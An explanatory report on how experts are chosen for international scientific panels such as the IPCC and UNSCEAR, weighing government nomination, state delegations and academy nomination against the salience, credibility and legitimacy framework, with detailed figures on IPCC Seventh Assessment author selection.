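# Choosing the Experts for a Scientific Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks: Academies, State Delegations and Government Nomination

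## What is an international scientific panel, and who can choose its members?

An international scientific panel is a group of experts from several countries who review existing research on a question and report to governments or international organisations. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which dates from 1988. The UN General Assembly set up an earlier panel, the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), in 1955, amid alarm over nuclear weapons tests. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) treat UNSCEAR as the template for much that followed. Such bodies are now common. The World Health Organization (WHO) alone had 43 expert advisory panels with 554 members in 2017, according to its *Introduction (Executive Summary) to the Reference Paper on Models*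 (2020), a background paper for a planned panel on drug-resistant infections.

A ministry, an academy of sciences, a committee of elected scientists or a single chair may choose the members of an international scientific panel. The choice matters because much of the panel's work is judgement, and other people would judge some things differently. Members decide which studies to trust, how sure to sound, and whether a minority view deserves a paragraph or a footnote.

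### What an assessment panel does

A panel produces an assessment, which is a structured expert review of existing research, written for decision-makers. IPCC authors work mostly from peer-reviewed studies. They use standard terms to grade the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement, and they must describe rival views that have significant scientific support. Outside experts comment on the first draft, then governments and experts both comment on the second. The IPCC's procedures (2013) require the summary for governments to be "policy-relevant but policy-neutral", so authors may tell a minister what a policy would probably achieve but must leave the choice to the minister.

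An assessment panel has a mandate and an official audience waiting for its findings, which distinguishes it from a research institute that does similar work. The National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis, an affiliate of the University of California, also brings together existing data, but it mainly produces papers, datasets and software, and WHO lists no role for governments in the center's work.

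Radiation protection shows most clearly how assessing risks can be separated from setting rules, which is a regulator's job. According to *Radiological protection revisited*, UNSCEAR estimates exposures, effects and risks; the International Commission on Radiological Protection adds ethical and practical considerations and builds a system of protection; and bodies including the International Atomic Energy Agency write the standards. In the UN General Assembly resolution *Efectos de las radiaciones atómicas* (December 2025), member states encouraged international bodies to keep using UNSCEAR's evaluations as the scientific basis for safety standards. Velasco and colleagues argue that this separation protects a panel's credibility by shielding its experts from political pressure. They cite UNSCEAR's seventy-year record, which is suggestive, but UNSCEAR could have lasted for other reasons, such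 as a secure budget. The separation also means that UNSCEAR depends on other bodies to act on its findings.

Negotiating bodies are harder to distinguish from panels. Their members are state representatives who bargain over commitments, as the parties to the UN climate convention do. But governments also approve the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers line by line, so some bargaining happens inside the panel too. Velasco and colleagues say this practice wins political support, but warn that it may shape what the summary stresses or softens. Without that support, governments can reject a panel's finished work. For example, more than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agriculture between 2005 and 2008, and the United States, Canada and Australia rejected the result.

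In IPCC usage, "the Panel" means the 195 member governments, and the scientists who write the reports are called "authors". This section uses "members" to mean the people who judge the science, whatever their title.

### The steps that fill a seat

Forming a scientific panel involves setting its mandate, calling for candidates, nominating, selecting and appointing members, and having them declare their interests. Some panels merge these steps or change their order, and a different actor can control each one.

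A panel's mandate sets the question it will answer and therefore the disciplines it will need. For an IPCC report, experts at a scoping meeting draft an outline, and member governments then agree on the scope, outline, schedule and budget. The search for authors begins only after governments have decided which chapters the report will have. The General Assembly went further with UNSCEAR and named the participating states when it founded the committee.

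The next step is the call, a notice that places are open. To answer an IPCC call, an expert fills in a form, prepares a CV in English of no more than four pages, and contacts the national focal point, the office through which a government sends its nominations. The IPCC takes no nominations after the deadline. These requirements are easy to meet, but scientists can only meet them if they hear about the call.

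Nomination means putting a person's name forward. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a global network of science, engineering and medical academies, scientists can be nominated to the IPCC by their country's focal point or by an observer organisation, a non-state or intergovernmental body admitted to IPCC sessions. Members of the IPCC Bureau, the scientists whom member governments elect to guide the work, can also suggest names. In Britain, the focal point is in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. It reviews each application and nominates the people who meet the criteria. The UK government's *Contributing to the IPCC* also states that nomination does not guarantee selection.

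Selection means choosing among the people nominated. The Bureau of the working group writing an IPCC report selects that report's authors. WHO's comparison lists selection among the member governments' tasks, but this is imprecise, because under the IPCC's procedures governments give general guidance and review. The Bureau must aim for a range of scientific views, a mix of newcomers and veterans, gender balance, and at least one and normally two or more authors from developing countries. It may also choose experts who are not on the lists but are "known through their publications and works". A government that leaves a scientist off its list therefore makes that person's selection less likely but does not rule it out.

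Appointment is the formal act that gives the selected person the seat. The IPCC has no separate step for it. Its Bureau chooses the authors and reports to the governments on how it chose them, and the secretariat announces the names. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, separates selection from appointment. Its executive director proposes a list and its management board appoints the members, for three years at a time and up to nine years on the same panel, according to *Is scientific assessment a scientific discipline?*.

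Candidates then complete a declaration of interests, disclosing jobs, funding and investments that bear on the subject. Someone, often the secretariat, decides whether any of these is a conflict of interest, meaning a current interest that could impair an expert's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. A strict reading at this stage can undo an earlier choice. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), a WHO agency that judges whether substances cause cancer, wants the best-qualified experts and no real or apparent conflicts, but *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* acknowledges that these aims clash when industry has paid for much of the research.

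An actor's power over a panel depends on how many of these steps it controls. An actor that only nominates can keep people off the list but cannot seat anyone, while one that only selects must choose from the names others submit. An actor that does both can appoint anyone who passes the conflict-of-interest check.

### Three main models and two alternatives

Under government nomination, governments propose candidates and a body within the panel selects from them. The IPCC is the standard example. The biodiversity panel, IPBES, adds a regional quota. Member states nominate the candidates for its Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which has five experts from each of the five UN regions.

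Under state delegation, states hold the seats and each state chooses the scientists to fill its own. UNSCEAR, which now has 31 member states, works this way. The General Assembly decides which states belong to the committee. The committee does not choose among rival candidates, so each state nominates, selects and appoints its scientists in a single decision.

In academy nomination, science academies or scientific unions (international associations of particular disciplines) nominate candidates, and their joint body selects the members. The InterAcademy Partnership and the International Science Council are two such joint bodies. The Council appoints the scientific committee of IRDR, a disaster research programme it sponsors with the UN's disaster-risk office. WHO notes that national governments founded many academies but gave them independent constitutions.

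In a chair-selected commission, a sponsor appoints one or two chairs, who recruit the other members without using nominating bodies, typically from people whose work they already know. The sponsor might be a journal, a foundation or the head of an international organisation.

In an open call, experts apply and an institution chooses among them using published criteria. EFSA recruits its panel members from applicants, as does the European Commission for its scientific committees. The Commission also keeps a reserve list of candidates from which it can later draw outside specialists.

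| Model | Who nominates | Who selects | Who appoints | Capacity in which members serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government nomination (IPCC authors) | Governments through focal points; also observer organisations and Bureau members | The Bureau of the working group | The same Bureau, which reports to the governments | Personal |
| State delegation (UNSCEAR) | Each member state, for its own seat | The same state | The same state; the General Assembly decides which states have seats | Member of a national delegation |
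| Academy nomination (InterAcademy Partnership, International Science Council) | Academies or scientific unions | Their joint body | The joint body, sometimes with a UN co-sponsor | Personal |
| Chair-selected commission | Nobody, or the chairs informally | The chairs | The chairs or the sponsor | Personal |
| Open call (EFSA) | The experts themselves | The executive director, who proposes a list | The management board | Personal |

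Many existing bodies combine more than one way of choosing members. WHO compared eleven organisations and found that six give governments some role, which varies widely, and five give them none. Governments and other interested groups nominate advisers for the UN's Global Environment Outlook. For the UN's expert panel on food security, the bureau of an intergovernmental committee appoints a twelve-member steering committee, which then writes its reports independently of government positions.

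### Personal capacity and representing a state

An expert who serves in a personal capacity speaks as an individual scientist and takes no instructions from a government or employer. IARC, for example, says that its working group members serve as individual scientists and do not represent their government or any organisation with which they have ties. A ministry can nominate an expert who then serves in a personal capacity, with no obligation to the ministry.

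A delegate, by contrast, represents a state, at least on paper. UNSCEAR lists the scientists behind its 2019 reports under the title *Members of national delegations attending the sixty-third to sixty-sixth sessions*. UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2010) presents the committee's views on its own size as the conclusions of the representatives of twenty member states. The same document shows that the seat belongs to the state, which can even include scientists from other countries in its delegation. Belgium's delegation had Dutch scientists, and Slovakia's had Czech ones.

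Diplomats argued over the status of UNSCEAR's members before the committee existed. The draft resolution asked each of eleven governments to send "one scientist". India, which thought of each country's members as a delegation, wanted the resolution to allow more than one. Its delegate argued in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 780th Meeting* (1955) that one scientist could not do the work alone and would have to choose colleagues himself, so governments would lose the power to choose their own representatives. Britain feared an unwieldy committee and wanted a gathering of experts, made up of eleven eminent people, with alternates and advisers, who commanded the respect of scientists everywhere. Ecuador, speaking for the Latin American countries, replied that geography, language and "above all, democratic considerations" mattered as well as science. UNSCEAR has kept something of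 both the Indian and British views, since its members represent states and the General Assembly still commends the committee for its independence of judgement.

How much the formal status is worth depends on the member's regular job. Most EFSA panel members are full-time employees of public organisations in the member states, and EFSA pays them only a daily allowance and their travel costs. *Key Principles for the Intergovernmental Science–Policy Panel on Chemicals and Waste*, a proposal for the design of a newer UN panel, would admit government scientists as independent experts. It acknowledges that they can publish findings in journals, but that their employers may forbid them to contradict official policy. These scientists would serve in a personal capacity but still have to consider how their employers might react. The status does protect them in one way, because a government cannot simply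 recall a member it did not appoint, as it can a delegate.

### A panel for every catastrophic hazard

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm, from any hazard, severe enough to cripple or end human civilisation. A cross-hazard panel would assess several such hazards together, for instance nuclear war, pandemics and volcanic eruptions, including how one might set off or worsen another. *The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)* (Bressler and Alstott, 2023) proposed a panel of this kind that would report disagreement among experts as readily as consensus. Choosing its members would be hard because the hazards are studied in unrelated disciplines, some of the people who know most about weapons or pathogens work in secret, and there is little evidence about events that have never happened.

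Choosing experts by the usual methods is difficult even for a panel on a single hazard. The UN's panel on the effects of nuclear war, which is due to report to the General Assembly in 2027, needed leaders from a range of scientific fields and from every region, according to Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025). If a panel also covers pandemics and volcanoes, no existing academy section, ministry or professional network knows the whole field well enough to draw up a list of candidates alone.

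WHO found only limited evidence on which design features make panels effective, so no league table exists to consult. Four tests make a comparison possible:

- Independence: can members reach and publish a conclusion that a government, employer or funder dislikes?
- Expertise: do the members between them know what the mandate requires?
- Speed: how long does it take to fill the seats and deliver an assessment?
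- Political uptake: how far do governments accept the findings and use them in decisions?

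## What makes one way of choosing experts better than another?

Judging a scientific panel by its independence, expertise, speed and political uptake requires an argument for why these four criteria matter more than others, such as cost. People usually look for that argument in a framework that environmental researchers developed around 2000 to understand why governments act on some scientific assessments and ignore others. According to the framework, people use scientific information when they find it salient (it bears on a decision they face), credible (the science seems sound) and legitimate (the process seems fair).

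### Who judges what

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) introduces the criteria through an imagined case in which one scientist advises one decision-maker. The scientist may answer a question the decision-maker never had. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the decision-maker must work out whom to believe. When a second decision-maker is added, the two decision-makers may disagree about how to frame the problem and whose concerns deserve attention.

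Salience is the relevance of information to the choices someone faces. The people making those choices, such as treaty negotiators or farmers, judge whether the information is salient. A report can lack salience because it comes too early or too late, or because it covers a continent when the reader manages a river. The Global Biodiversity Assessment lacked salience because its intended audience, the parties to the biodiversity convention, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored its findings.

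Information is credible to someone if they see it as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Other specialists can check this themselves, but most ministers have to judge "by proxy", from the people who took part, the organisations behind them, and any sign that vested interests determined the result. For readers who will never open the technical chapters, the list of members is a large part of the reason to believe the report. Once a panel has a record of being right, that also adds to its credibility.

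A process is legitimate to someone who sees it as unbiased and as politically and procedurally fair. Anyone with a stake may judge this, and those who doubt an international panel often come from countries that had little part in its work. They look at who did and did not take part, and at how the organisers chose. A panel with excellent members can still lose legitimacy if one country drew up the list in private.

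An assessment needs enough credibility, relevance and legitimacy with several audiences at once, and more of one does not make up for too little of another. Several governments rejected the agricultural assessment even though, in the view of Velasco and colleagues, it was rigorous. Scientists who design panels tend to worry about credibility first, since their own careers depend on it. Cash, by then a utilities regulator in Massachusetts, warned an academic conference against this habit and added that credibility might rarely be the most important of the three.

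### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the framework grew out of the Global Environmental Assessment project, a research programme that ran for several years and compared assessments on subjects from acid rain to biodiversity. The researchers had expected the content of the reports, and above all their credibility, to explain why some had more influence than others. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) recount in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* that a review halfway through the project convinced the researchers that the report was the wrong thing to study in almost every case. The dealings among scientists, officials and other interested people before and after publication mattered more, and credibility was only one of three things that users cared about.

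The project's researchers then re-examined their cases using the three criteria. The resulting book has nine case chapters, on subjects as varied as the talks that led to the 2000 biosafety protocol, India's response to climate assessments, and farmers in Zimbabwe deciding whether to use a rainfall forecast when planting.

Cash and his co-authors drew on a literature review, a series of workshops with scientists and officials, and case studies of groundwater in the American Great Plains, El Niño forecasts in the Pacific and southern Africa, plant breeding at an international maize and wheat centre, and North Atlantic fisheries. The most persuasive evidence comes from paired cases. In southwest Nebraska, a water manager and a farm adviser brought farmers, federal hydrologists and university researchers together to model the aquifer. The farmers and state officials said what they wanted to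 know, such as what a cap on pumping would do, while the scientists kept control of the research and its peer review. Several Texas districts had no such links, and by the late 1990s their managers wanted to limit pumping but lacked a model that could convince local people. The contrast suggests that these links helped, though Nebraska and Texas also have different water laws.

This evidence supports the framework less strongly than its popularity might suggest. Clark and his co-authors say they set out to explore propositions and leave hypothesis testing to others. Some of the cases that illustrate the criteria are also where the criteria came from, so a good fit was likely. There is also a different explanation in at least one chapter, where Stacy VanDeveer attributes the growing influence of acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe largely to changes in the region's politics,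 which were much greater than the changes in the assessments themselves.

*Information as Influence*, by Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, lists rules on participation as one way an institution can reach the three thresholds, which is the reason to apply the framework to panel membership. But none of the nine case chapters sets out to compare two ways of picking members for otherwise similar panels.

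### When one gain costs another

Strengthening one of the three qualities often weakens another. Suppose a panel has twenty scientists, all chosen by other scientists, and its sponsors decide to give eight of the seats to government nominees.

Government nomination probably makes a panel more legitimate to governments, because a ministry that has nominated an expert has a reason to follow the work and less excuse to call it foreign. Bert Bolin, the first chair of the IPCC, made this argument when developing countries balked at the panel's first report. He said many of them did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had played no part, and asked, "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) quotes him in support of its main advice to the planned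 panel on drug-resistant infections, which is to involve the people who will have to act on the findings. The advice is based on long study of the IPCC and on interviews and roundtables with people who have worked in it or researched it.

The panel may lose credibility among scientists, who will wonder whether a ministry picked its nominee for knowledge or for tact. One obviously weak appointment can lower their opinion of the other nineteen members. Clark and his co-authors describe the same dilemma as a choice between the "best" scientists and people who may know less but are trusted by the relevant governments.

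How bad the trade is depends on whom the governments name. If the original twenty all came from Europe and North America, a nominee from Bangladesh who knows the local flood records improves both the science and the fairness. Cash and his co-authors call such cases complementarities, and one of their examples is adding scientists from developing countries. It also matters whether anyone can reject a nominee. Nobody can when governments are guaranteed eight seats, but a committee that selects from a longer list can refuse the weak candidates and still let governments feel that they took part.

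Governments can also influence a panel by means other than its membership. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested that a UN panel on artificial intelligence should have an expert committee whose members have no direct ties to government or industry, along with four working groups that could each include up to three experts with industry ties. An open process would produce nominations for the committee, the UN Secretary-General would draw up a slate, and a council of 40 member states would approve it. The council could also amend the annual report by a two-thirds majority on each change. This keeps officials off the expert committee but lets them edit the text, which a scientist who distrusts government nominees may not find much better. Some participants in the roundtables that Hughes and her co-authors held preferred a smaller role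 for governments, which would approve the outline and comment on drafts but leave final decisions on the text to the authors. If that is enough to secure governments' support, government nominees may be unnecessary.

### Objections to the framework

The most obvious difficulty is measuring these qualities. Cash and his co-authors argue that an assessment fails if it falls below a threshold on any one of them, but they say the threshold varies between issues and over time, and they don't try to locate it. Anyone can therefore explain a failure afterwards by saying that the assessment must have fallen below one of the thresholds. To test the claim, researchers would need to ask ministries and scientists what they thought of a panel before it reported, and then watch what they did.

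Defenders can answer that the claim was always modest. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the journal article that set out the framework, states only that efforts to put science to use are "more likely to be effective" when they raise all three qualities together. The framework is therefore a reasonable checklist for someone designing a panel, but not a theory that has survived many tests, and this has changed little since 2003. In *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World*, Cash and Belloy (2020) asked whether the model still helped in an age of digital media and "post-truth" politics, and described their own favourable answer as tentative.

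The criteria also overlap. Who took part is evidence of both credibility and legitimacy, and Bolin used the word "credibility" for what the framework would mostly call legitimacy. The two were hard to separate in a dispute over cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. Government stock assessments used catch data from the offshore fleet but had no comparable way to include the falling catches that inshore fishermen were reporting. The inshore fishermen called the process unfair (a complaint about legitimacy) and thought the numbers were wrong (a complaint about credibility). The cod stock then collapsed. The remedies for the two complaints, a role in the assessment and better data, were nearly the same in this case, though the labels may still be useful where they suggest different remedies. Canada later opened its assessments to more of the people affected, and early interviews suggested that both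 credibility and legitimacy improved.

A more serious objection is that the framework describes what people think of an assessment, not whether it is correct. Clark and his co-authors say explicitly that the three qualities are users' judgements, not properties of the assessment. Later writers have sometimes blurred this distinction. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, a study of how the design of such committees affects their advice, uses "quality" where Cash and his co-authors used "credibility", and quality seems to be something a report has regardless of what its users think. *From regional climate models to usable information* ties credibility to standards that scientists widely accept, which brings it closer to accuracy but does not make the two the same.

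The best reply is that the framework is meant to explain influence, and that accuracy eventually affects perceived credibility because users can check whether the scientists were right. They can check weather forecasts every week. But they may never get to check the judgments of a panel on nuclear war or very large eruptions, or may do so only when it is too late to choose better experts. Perceived credibility on catastrophic risks could therefore drift far from the truth before anyone noticed.

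### From three criteria to four tests

The tests of independence, expertise, speed and political uptake come from this framework, but they do not line up with it neatly.

The expertise criterion is adapted from the credibility criterion, but it covers only what the members know, while credibility also depends on their reputation. A Nobel laureate in physics might make a pandemic panel more credible to many governments without adding to its expertise.

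Independence affects both credibility and legitimacy. Scientists have more reason to believe a conclusion that no ministry could have blocked, and each government has more reason to think the process fair if no rival controlled it. But Cash and his co-authors also count accountability to both sides as a source of legitimacy. The water managers in their Great Plains study answered to both a locally elected board and state regulators, which gave each side some assurance that its interests counted. A panel that answered to no government would be very independent, but some governments would consider it illegitimate for that reason.

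Speed is only one part of salience. The political declaration of the 2025 UN ocean conference, which Velasco and her co-authors quote, lists timeliness and salience separately when it asks for "timely, credible and salient" information. A salient report must also answer the right question at the right scale, but that depends mainly on who writes the mandate, so it helps less in deciding who should pick the members.

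Political uptake differs from salience, credibility and legitimacy because it is the result they should help to bring about. It is also narrower than influence as Clark and his co-authors came to define it. They first counted changes in policy and behaviour, then added changes in goals, beliefs and the public agenda, because an assessment may work slowly and indirectly. Uptake by governments is easier to observe, which is a good practical reason to use it, but it misses some of that slower influence.

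Legitimacy has no separate test. The independence and uptake tests each cover part of it, but together they don't cover all of it. People in a country with no seat could fairly object to a panel that passed all four tests.

| Test | Link to the framework | What one can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Credibility and legitimacy | Who can veto a name or recall a member; the share of members employed by governments; who approves the final text |
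| Expertise | Credibility | Whether each discipline the mandate needs has a member who has published in it |
| Speed | The timeliness part of salience | Months from mandate to full membership, and from mandate to first report |
| Political uptake | The outcome that the three qualities help to explain | Formal use in a treaty or standard; recorded approvals, reservations and rejections |

Two people can look up these indicators and get the same answer, but the indicators still need careful interpretation. An unused veto may be harmless, or it may deter people from proposing anyone who would be vetoed. The share of members employed by governments depends on whether professors at state universities count, and a civil servant with a permanent post may speak more freely than a researcher on a short contract. Publications show that a member knows a field, but not how well that person weighs evidence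 from other fields. Judging a panel by how many months it takes to produce a first report favors thin reports over thorough ones.

A panel can influence governments long before a treaty gives its reports a formal role. IPCC reports supplied shared knowledge for the climate convention of 1992, but according to Hughes and her co-authors, the reports gained a formal role in checking countries' progress only with the Paris Agreement of 2015. Formal use also doesn't prove that the panel influenced a decision, since governments sometimes cite a report to support what they already meant to do.

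None of these indicators shows whether a panel's findings were right. The Canadian cod assessments would have scored well on expertise and uptake, because they came from qualified scientists working closely with the department that managed the fishery, but the state of the cod stock eventually showed that they were wrong. With a hazard that has never struck at full scale, outsiders can check only parts of the argument, such as how much soot a burning city sends into the upper atmosphere or how long a factory needs to switch to a new vaccine.

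## How does the IPCC turn government nominations into author teams?

Government nomination is easiest to examine at the IPCC, because its working groups publish how many people they considered, how many they chose and how they chose them. In 2025 they formed the author teams for the Seventh Assessment Report. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and how people can adapt, and Working Group III ways to limit it.

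### From outline to invitation

Governments agree on what an IPCC report will cover before experts are nominated to write it. For the Seventh Assessment, a scoping meeting in Kuala Lumpur drafted the outlines of the working group reports in December 2024, and member governments agreed them in Hangzhou at the end of February 2025. Hannah Hughes, who has studied the IPCC through interviews and its internal documents, notes in *The Order of Scientific Assessment* that before the Fourth Assessment the IPCC picked authors first and finished the outline afterwards. It changed the order partly because the people running the Third Assessment found that they lacked experts for some sections.

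On 7 March 2025 the IPCC (2025) wrote to every government's focal point, or to the foreign ministry where there was none, asking for nominations by 17 April. Each nomination had to specify the chapters and the role. A coordinating lead author runs a chapter, lead authors write its sections, and review editors check that the authors deal properly with comments on the drafts. The UK government's *IPCC Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2025), published on 11 March, gave the British focal point's earlier deadline of 10 April. The flood scientist therefore had thirty days to find the notice and submit the form with her CV. She could also have approached an observer organisation, or hoped that a Bureau member would suggest her. The working groups ran almost twenty regional webinars to reach people who might miss the call, but these did not start until 31 March, and one for East Africa took place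 two days before the IPCC's deadline.

After the call closed, Working Group I's technical support unit, which staffs the group's Bureau, spent a week compiling the 1,019 nominations and mapping the candidates' expertise with keywords the Bureau had agreed. In the IPCC's general description of the next steps, each Bureau member states first and second preferences, and the support unit uses these and the selection criteria to draft a list. The Bureau then comments on the draft and approves the final version.

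In 2025 each working group chose its authors differently. According to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group I* (2025), Bureau members looked for fifteen candidates per chapter, including three possible chapter leaders, and then cut the list to between nine and eleven. The co-chairs, the two scientists who lead the group, proposed teams on 6 June. The Bureau agreed on the chapter leaders four days later and met in Geneva on 30 June and 1 July to settle the rest of the teams. Working Group II asked each Bureau member to name sixty people across the whole report, and its co-chairs then drafted the teams, according to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group II* (2025). In Working Group III, according to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group III* (2025), Bureau members ranked the nominees separately for almost six weeks before discussing them, which should have made it harder for one persuasive colleague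 to sway the choice.

The three groups presented their lists to the full Bureau on 2 July, and invitations went out over the following weeks. Two people declined invitations from Working Group I, and its Bureau agreed on replacements. On 18 August the IPCC (2025) announced that it had appointed 664 experts, less than six months after governments had agreed on the outlines. Nominees who are not selected receive an invitation to review the drafts.

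### The selection criteria

Under the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2013), a Bureau should balance expertise and views, geography, previous IPCC experience and gender. These four aims have no set weights, so a Bureau must use its judgement when choosing between a better-published candidate and one from an unrepresented region. Regional chapters should draw on experts from the region but can include outsiders with something essential to add. In its call for the Seventh Assessment, the IPCC also sought practitioners and policymakers, and Working Group III wanted chapter leaders who could coordinate an international team.

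Expertise seems the easiest of the four to measure. Hughes reports that in the Fifth and Sixth Assessments all three working groups used publication records and impact factors, including the h-index, the largest number *h* for which a scientist has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Such measures favour people at wealthy universities who write in English. Hughes cites a 2003 study of a widely used journal index, which found that 66% of the science journals and 85% of the social science journals came from English-speaking countries. Hughes also cites a Reuters ranking of the top thousand climate scientists that included only five in Africa. A Bureau that relied on citations alone would struggle to meet the geographical aim, and selectors have sometimes adjusted the measures to suit a region.

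### Who was nominated and who got in

About 18% of the IPCC's 3,771 nominations led to a place on an author team. The success rate for individuals was probably a little higher, because 3,771 is the sum of the three working groups' lists and many experts were on more than one. Competition has grown since the Sixth Assessment, which drew 2,858 nominations and had 721 authors, so roughly one nomination in four succeeded.

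| | Nominated, Seventh Assessment | Chosen, Seventh Assessment | Chosen, Sixth Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, including review editors | 3,771 | 664 | 721 |
| From developing countries and transition economies | 49% | 51% | 44% |
| Women | 38% | 46% | 33% |

The Bureaus favoured women, at least in the sense that 21% of women's nominations succeeded, compared with 16% of men's. Candidates from developing countries and economies in transition had only a slight advantage, with a success rate of 18% compared with 17% for everyone else. Their share of authors rose mostly because they made up a larger share of nominees. In Working Groups I and II, which published nomination figures for both assessments, their share rose from 44% to 49% of nominees and from 43% to 51% of authors. Efforts to diversify a panel may therefore achieve more before the nomination deadline than after it.

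Success also varied a good deal by region. The figures below combine Working Groups I and II, because Working Group III did not give a regional breakdown.

| Region | Nominated | Chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 670 | 73 | 11% |
| Europe | 824 | 122 | 15% |
| North and Central America and the Caribbean | 370 | 78 | 21% |
| Africa | 286 | 66 | 23% |
| South America | 214 | 50 | 23% |
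| South-West Pacific | 196 | 53 | 27% |

The two groups do not explain why Asian candidates had such a low success rate. Perhaps a few large countries nominated many people in the same fields, and Bureaus that wanted a spread of countries chose only some of them. The two regions with the most nominees had the lowest success rates, so a government that nominates more people cannot count on winning proportionally more seats.

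Experience made the biggest difference. In the same two groups, 37% of nominees who had already been IPCC authors or review editors were selected, compared with 13% of those who had not. Veterans know how an assessment works, so it makes sense to have some in every chapter. But critics have long accused the IPCC of being a closed circle, and Hughes attributes the attention to newcomers partly to the 2009 release of climate scientists' emails from the University of East Anglia, which strengthened that suspicion.

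### Why one count finds 111 countries and another 90

The IPCC says its new authors come from 111 countries. Tandon (2025) counted 90 in *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief. Carbon Brief used the country where each author works, because it wanted to compare all the assessments since 1990 and older IPCC reports do not list citizenship. The IPCC appears to have counted citizenships, since Working Group I describes its own authors as coming from "62 citizenships".

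Counting authors by workplace gives fewer countries because scientists from many countries move to a few that have large research budgets. If the only Kenyan author worked in London, Kenya would be in the IPCC's count but not in Carbon Brief's. Britain has the most authors by workplace, 59, but 28 of them are citizens of other countries.

How balanced the teams look also depends on the measure. Half of the authors are citizens of countries in the global south, but only 42% work there, which is still a record. The lower figure may matter more for legitimacy, because a government that wants its own scientists to take part may not be satisfied with a citizen who left twenty years ago. That person may still know the country's language and landscape far better than a colleague from elsewhere, though.

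### Focal points as gatekeepers

A focal point decides how widely to advertise the call and which applicants to put forward. According to Tandon, focal points pass on a subset of the applications they receive. Some hardly filter them, however. The UK government commits to nominating everyone who meets the criteria. Hughes reports that, for the Fifth Assessment, a small panel of experts reviewed 154 British applications and the ministry forwarded all of them.

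Even with open access, five institutions supplied 32 of the 63 British authors in the Fifth Assessment: the Met Office's Hadley Centre and the universities of Exeter, Oxford, Cambridge and East Anglia. In the IPCC's early days, the British government knew many of its nominees through research it had commissioned, often from the Hadley Centre or East Anglia, and these older centres still supply many authors.

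Other wealthy countries keep lists of past authors, hold workshops or convene committees to help choose nominees. Over the first four assessments, Australia and New Zealand supplied about five times as many authors as the average country. Hughes attributes this to national investment in the IPCC, established nomination procedures and a long-standing presence on the Bureau.

In some countries the focal point nominates nobody. When the IPCC surveyed its members about the Fourth Assessment, half of the respondents from developing countries and transition economies said they had nominated no experts, while more than 90% of those from developed countries had nominated some. This is weak evidence, because only 38 of 194 member countries replied, and the half that nominated nobody was only about eleven countries. Hughes suspects that failure to nominate was more common than the survey suggests,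 on the reasonable assumption that focal points that answer a survey take more interest in the IPCC than those that ignore it.

The InterAcademy Council's 2010 review of the IPCC recorded complaints from developing-country scientists that focal points did not know who the relevant experts were, or cared more about politics than scientific qualifications. Outsiders can check for ignorance or neglect by looking for countries with no nominees. Political filtering is much harder to detect, because a scientist whom a ministry leaves out never appears on the IPCC's lists.

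Scientists whose own focal point is unhelpful have sought nomination through an international organisation or a richer country's focal point. Future Earth, an international network of sustainability researchers, nominated 27 people for the Seventh Assessment, and five got places. That success rate of 18.5% is close to the 17.6% for all nominations, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 38%. Observer organisations' nominees could therefore be much less likely than governments' nominees to get places, or twice as likely.

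Even a larger sample would be hard to interpret, because an organisation with a short list may nominate stronger candidates than a ministry that forwards everyone, and some candidates may have had both kinds of nomination. At least 24 other members of Future Earth's networks became authors of the Seventh Assessment without Future Earth nominating them. The working groups report their nominees' sex and experience but not who nominated them, which a proper comparison would need.

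### How independent is the choice?

No single government can place a scientist on an author team. No country has a reserved seat, and the Bureaus rejected more than four in five nominations for the Seventh Assessment. A government also can't easily keep out everyone it dislikes, because observer organisations and Bureau members can nominate too. The United States had 55 authors, second only to Britain, although its government had disrupted the usual federal nomination process.

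Governments also had no chance to strike out names before the invitations went out in 2025. The working groups sent the invitations in July and August but did not report to the plenary, the meeting of all member governments, until the end of October in Lima, when the authors were already preparing for their first meeting. Hughes describes the final lists as subject to the plenary's approval, but the written rules provide only for "general guidance and review". During the Fifth Assessment, the full Bureau, rather than the plenary, sent a list back and asked Working Group I to reconsider the geographical balance. The people who had compiled the list complained that many focal points in developing countries had nominated nobody.

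Governments as a group, however, have a great deal of influence. They elect the Bureau, most recently in Nairobi in July 2023, and Bureau members may bring a representative of their government to its sessions. Elections that have to satisfy every region don't always produce good judges of science. One member of Working Group II's Bureau told the 2010 review that only one colleague in six had been "really helpful" with tasks such as choosing authors, and that three had been unprepared. This is one frustrated person's account, and Hughes sees such remarks as part of a culture that overlooks how few resources colleagues from poorer countries have.

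The Bureau can also choose experts who are not on the lists but whom it knows through their publications, which should limit focal points' power to exclude people. The IPCC seems to have made little use of this right in 2025, since its announcement describes the 664 as nominees of governments and observer organisations. A Bureau is also unlikely to notice the absence of scientists who publish little in the major English-language journals, and these may be most of the local experts in countries with weak focal points.

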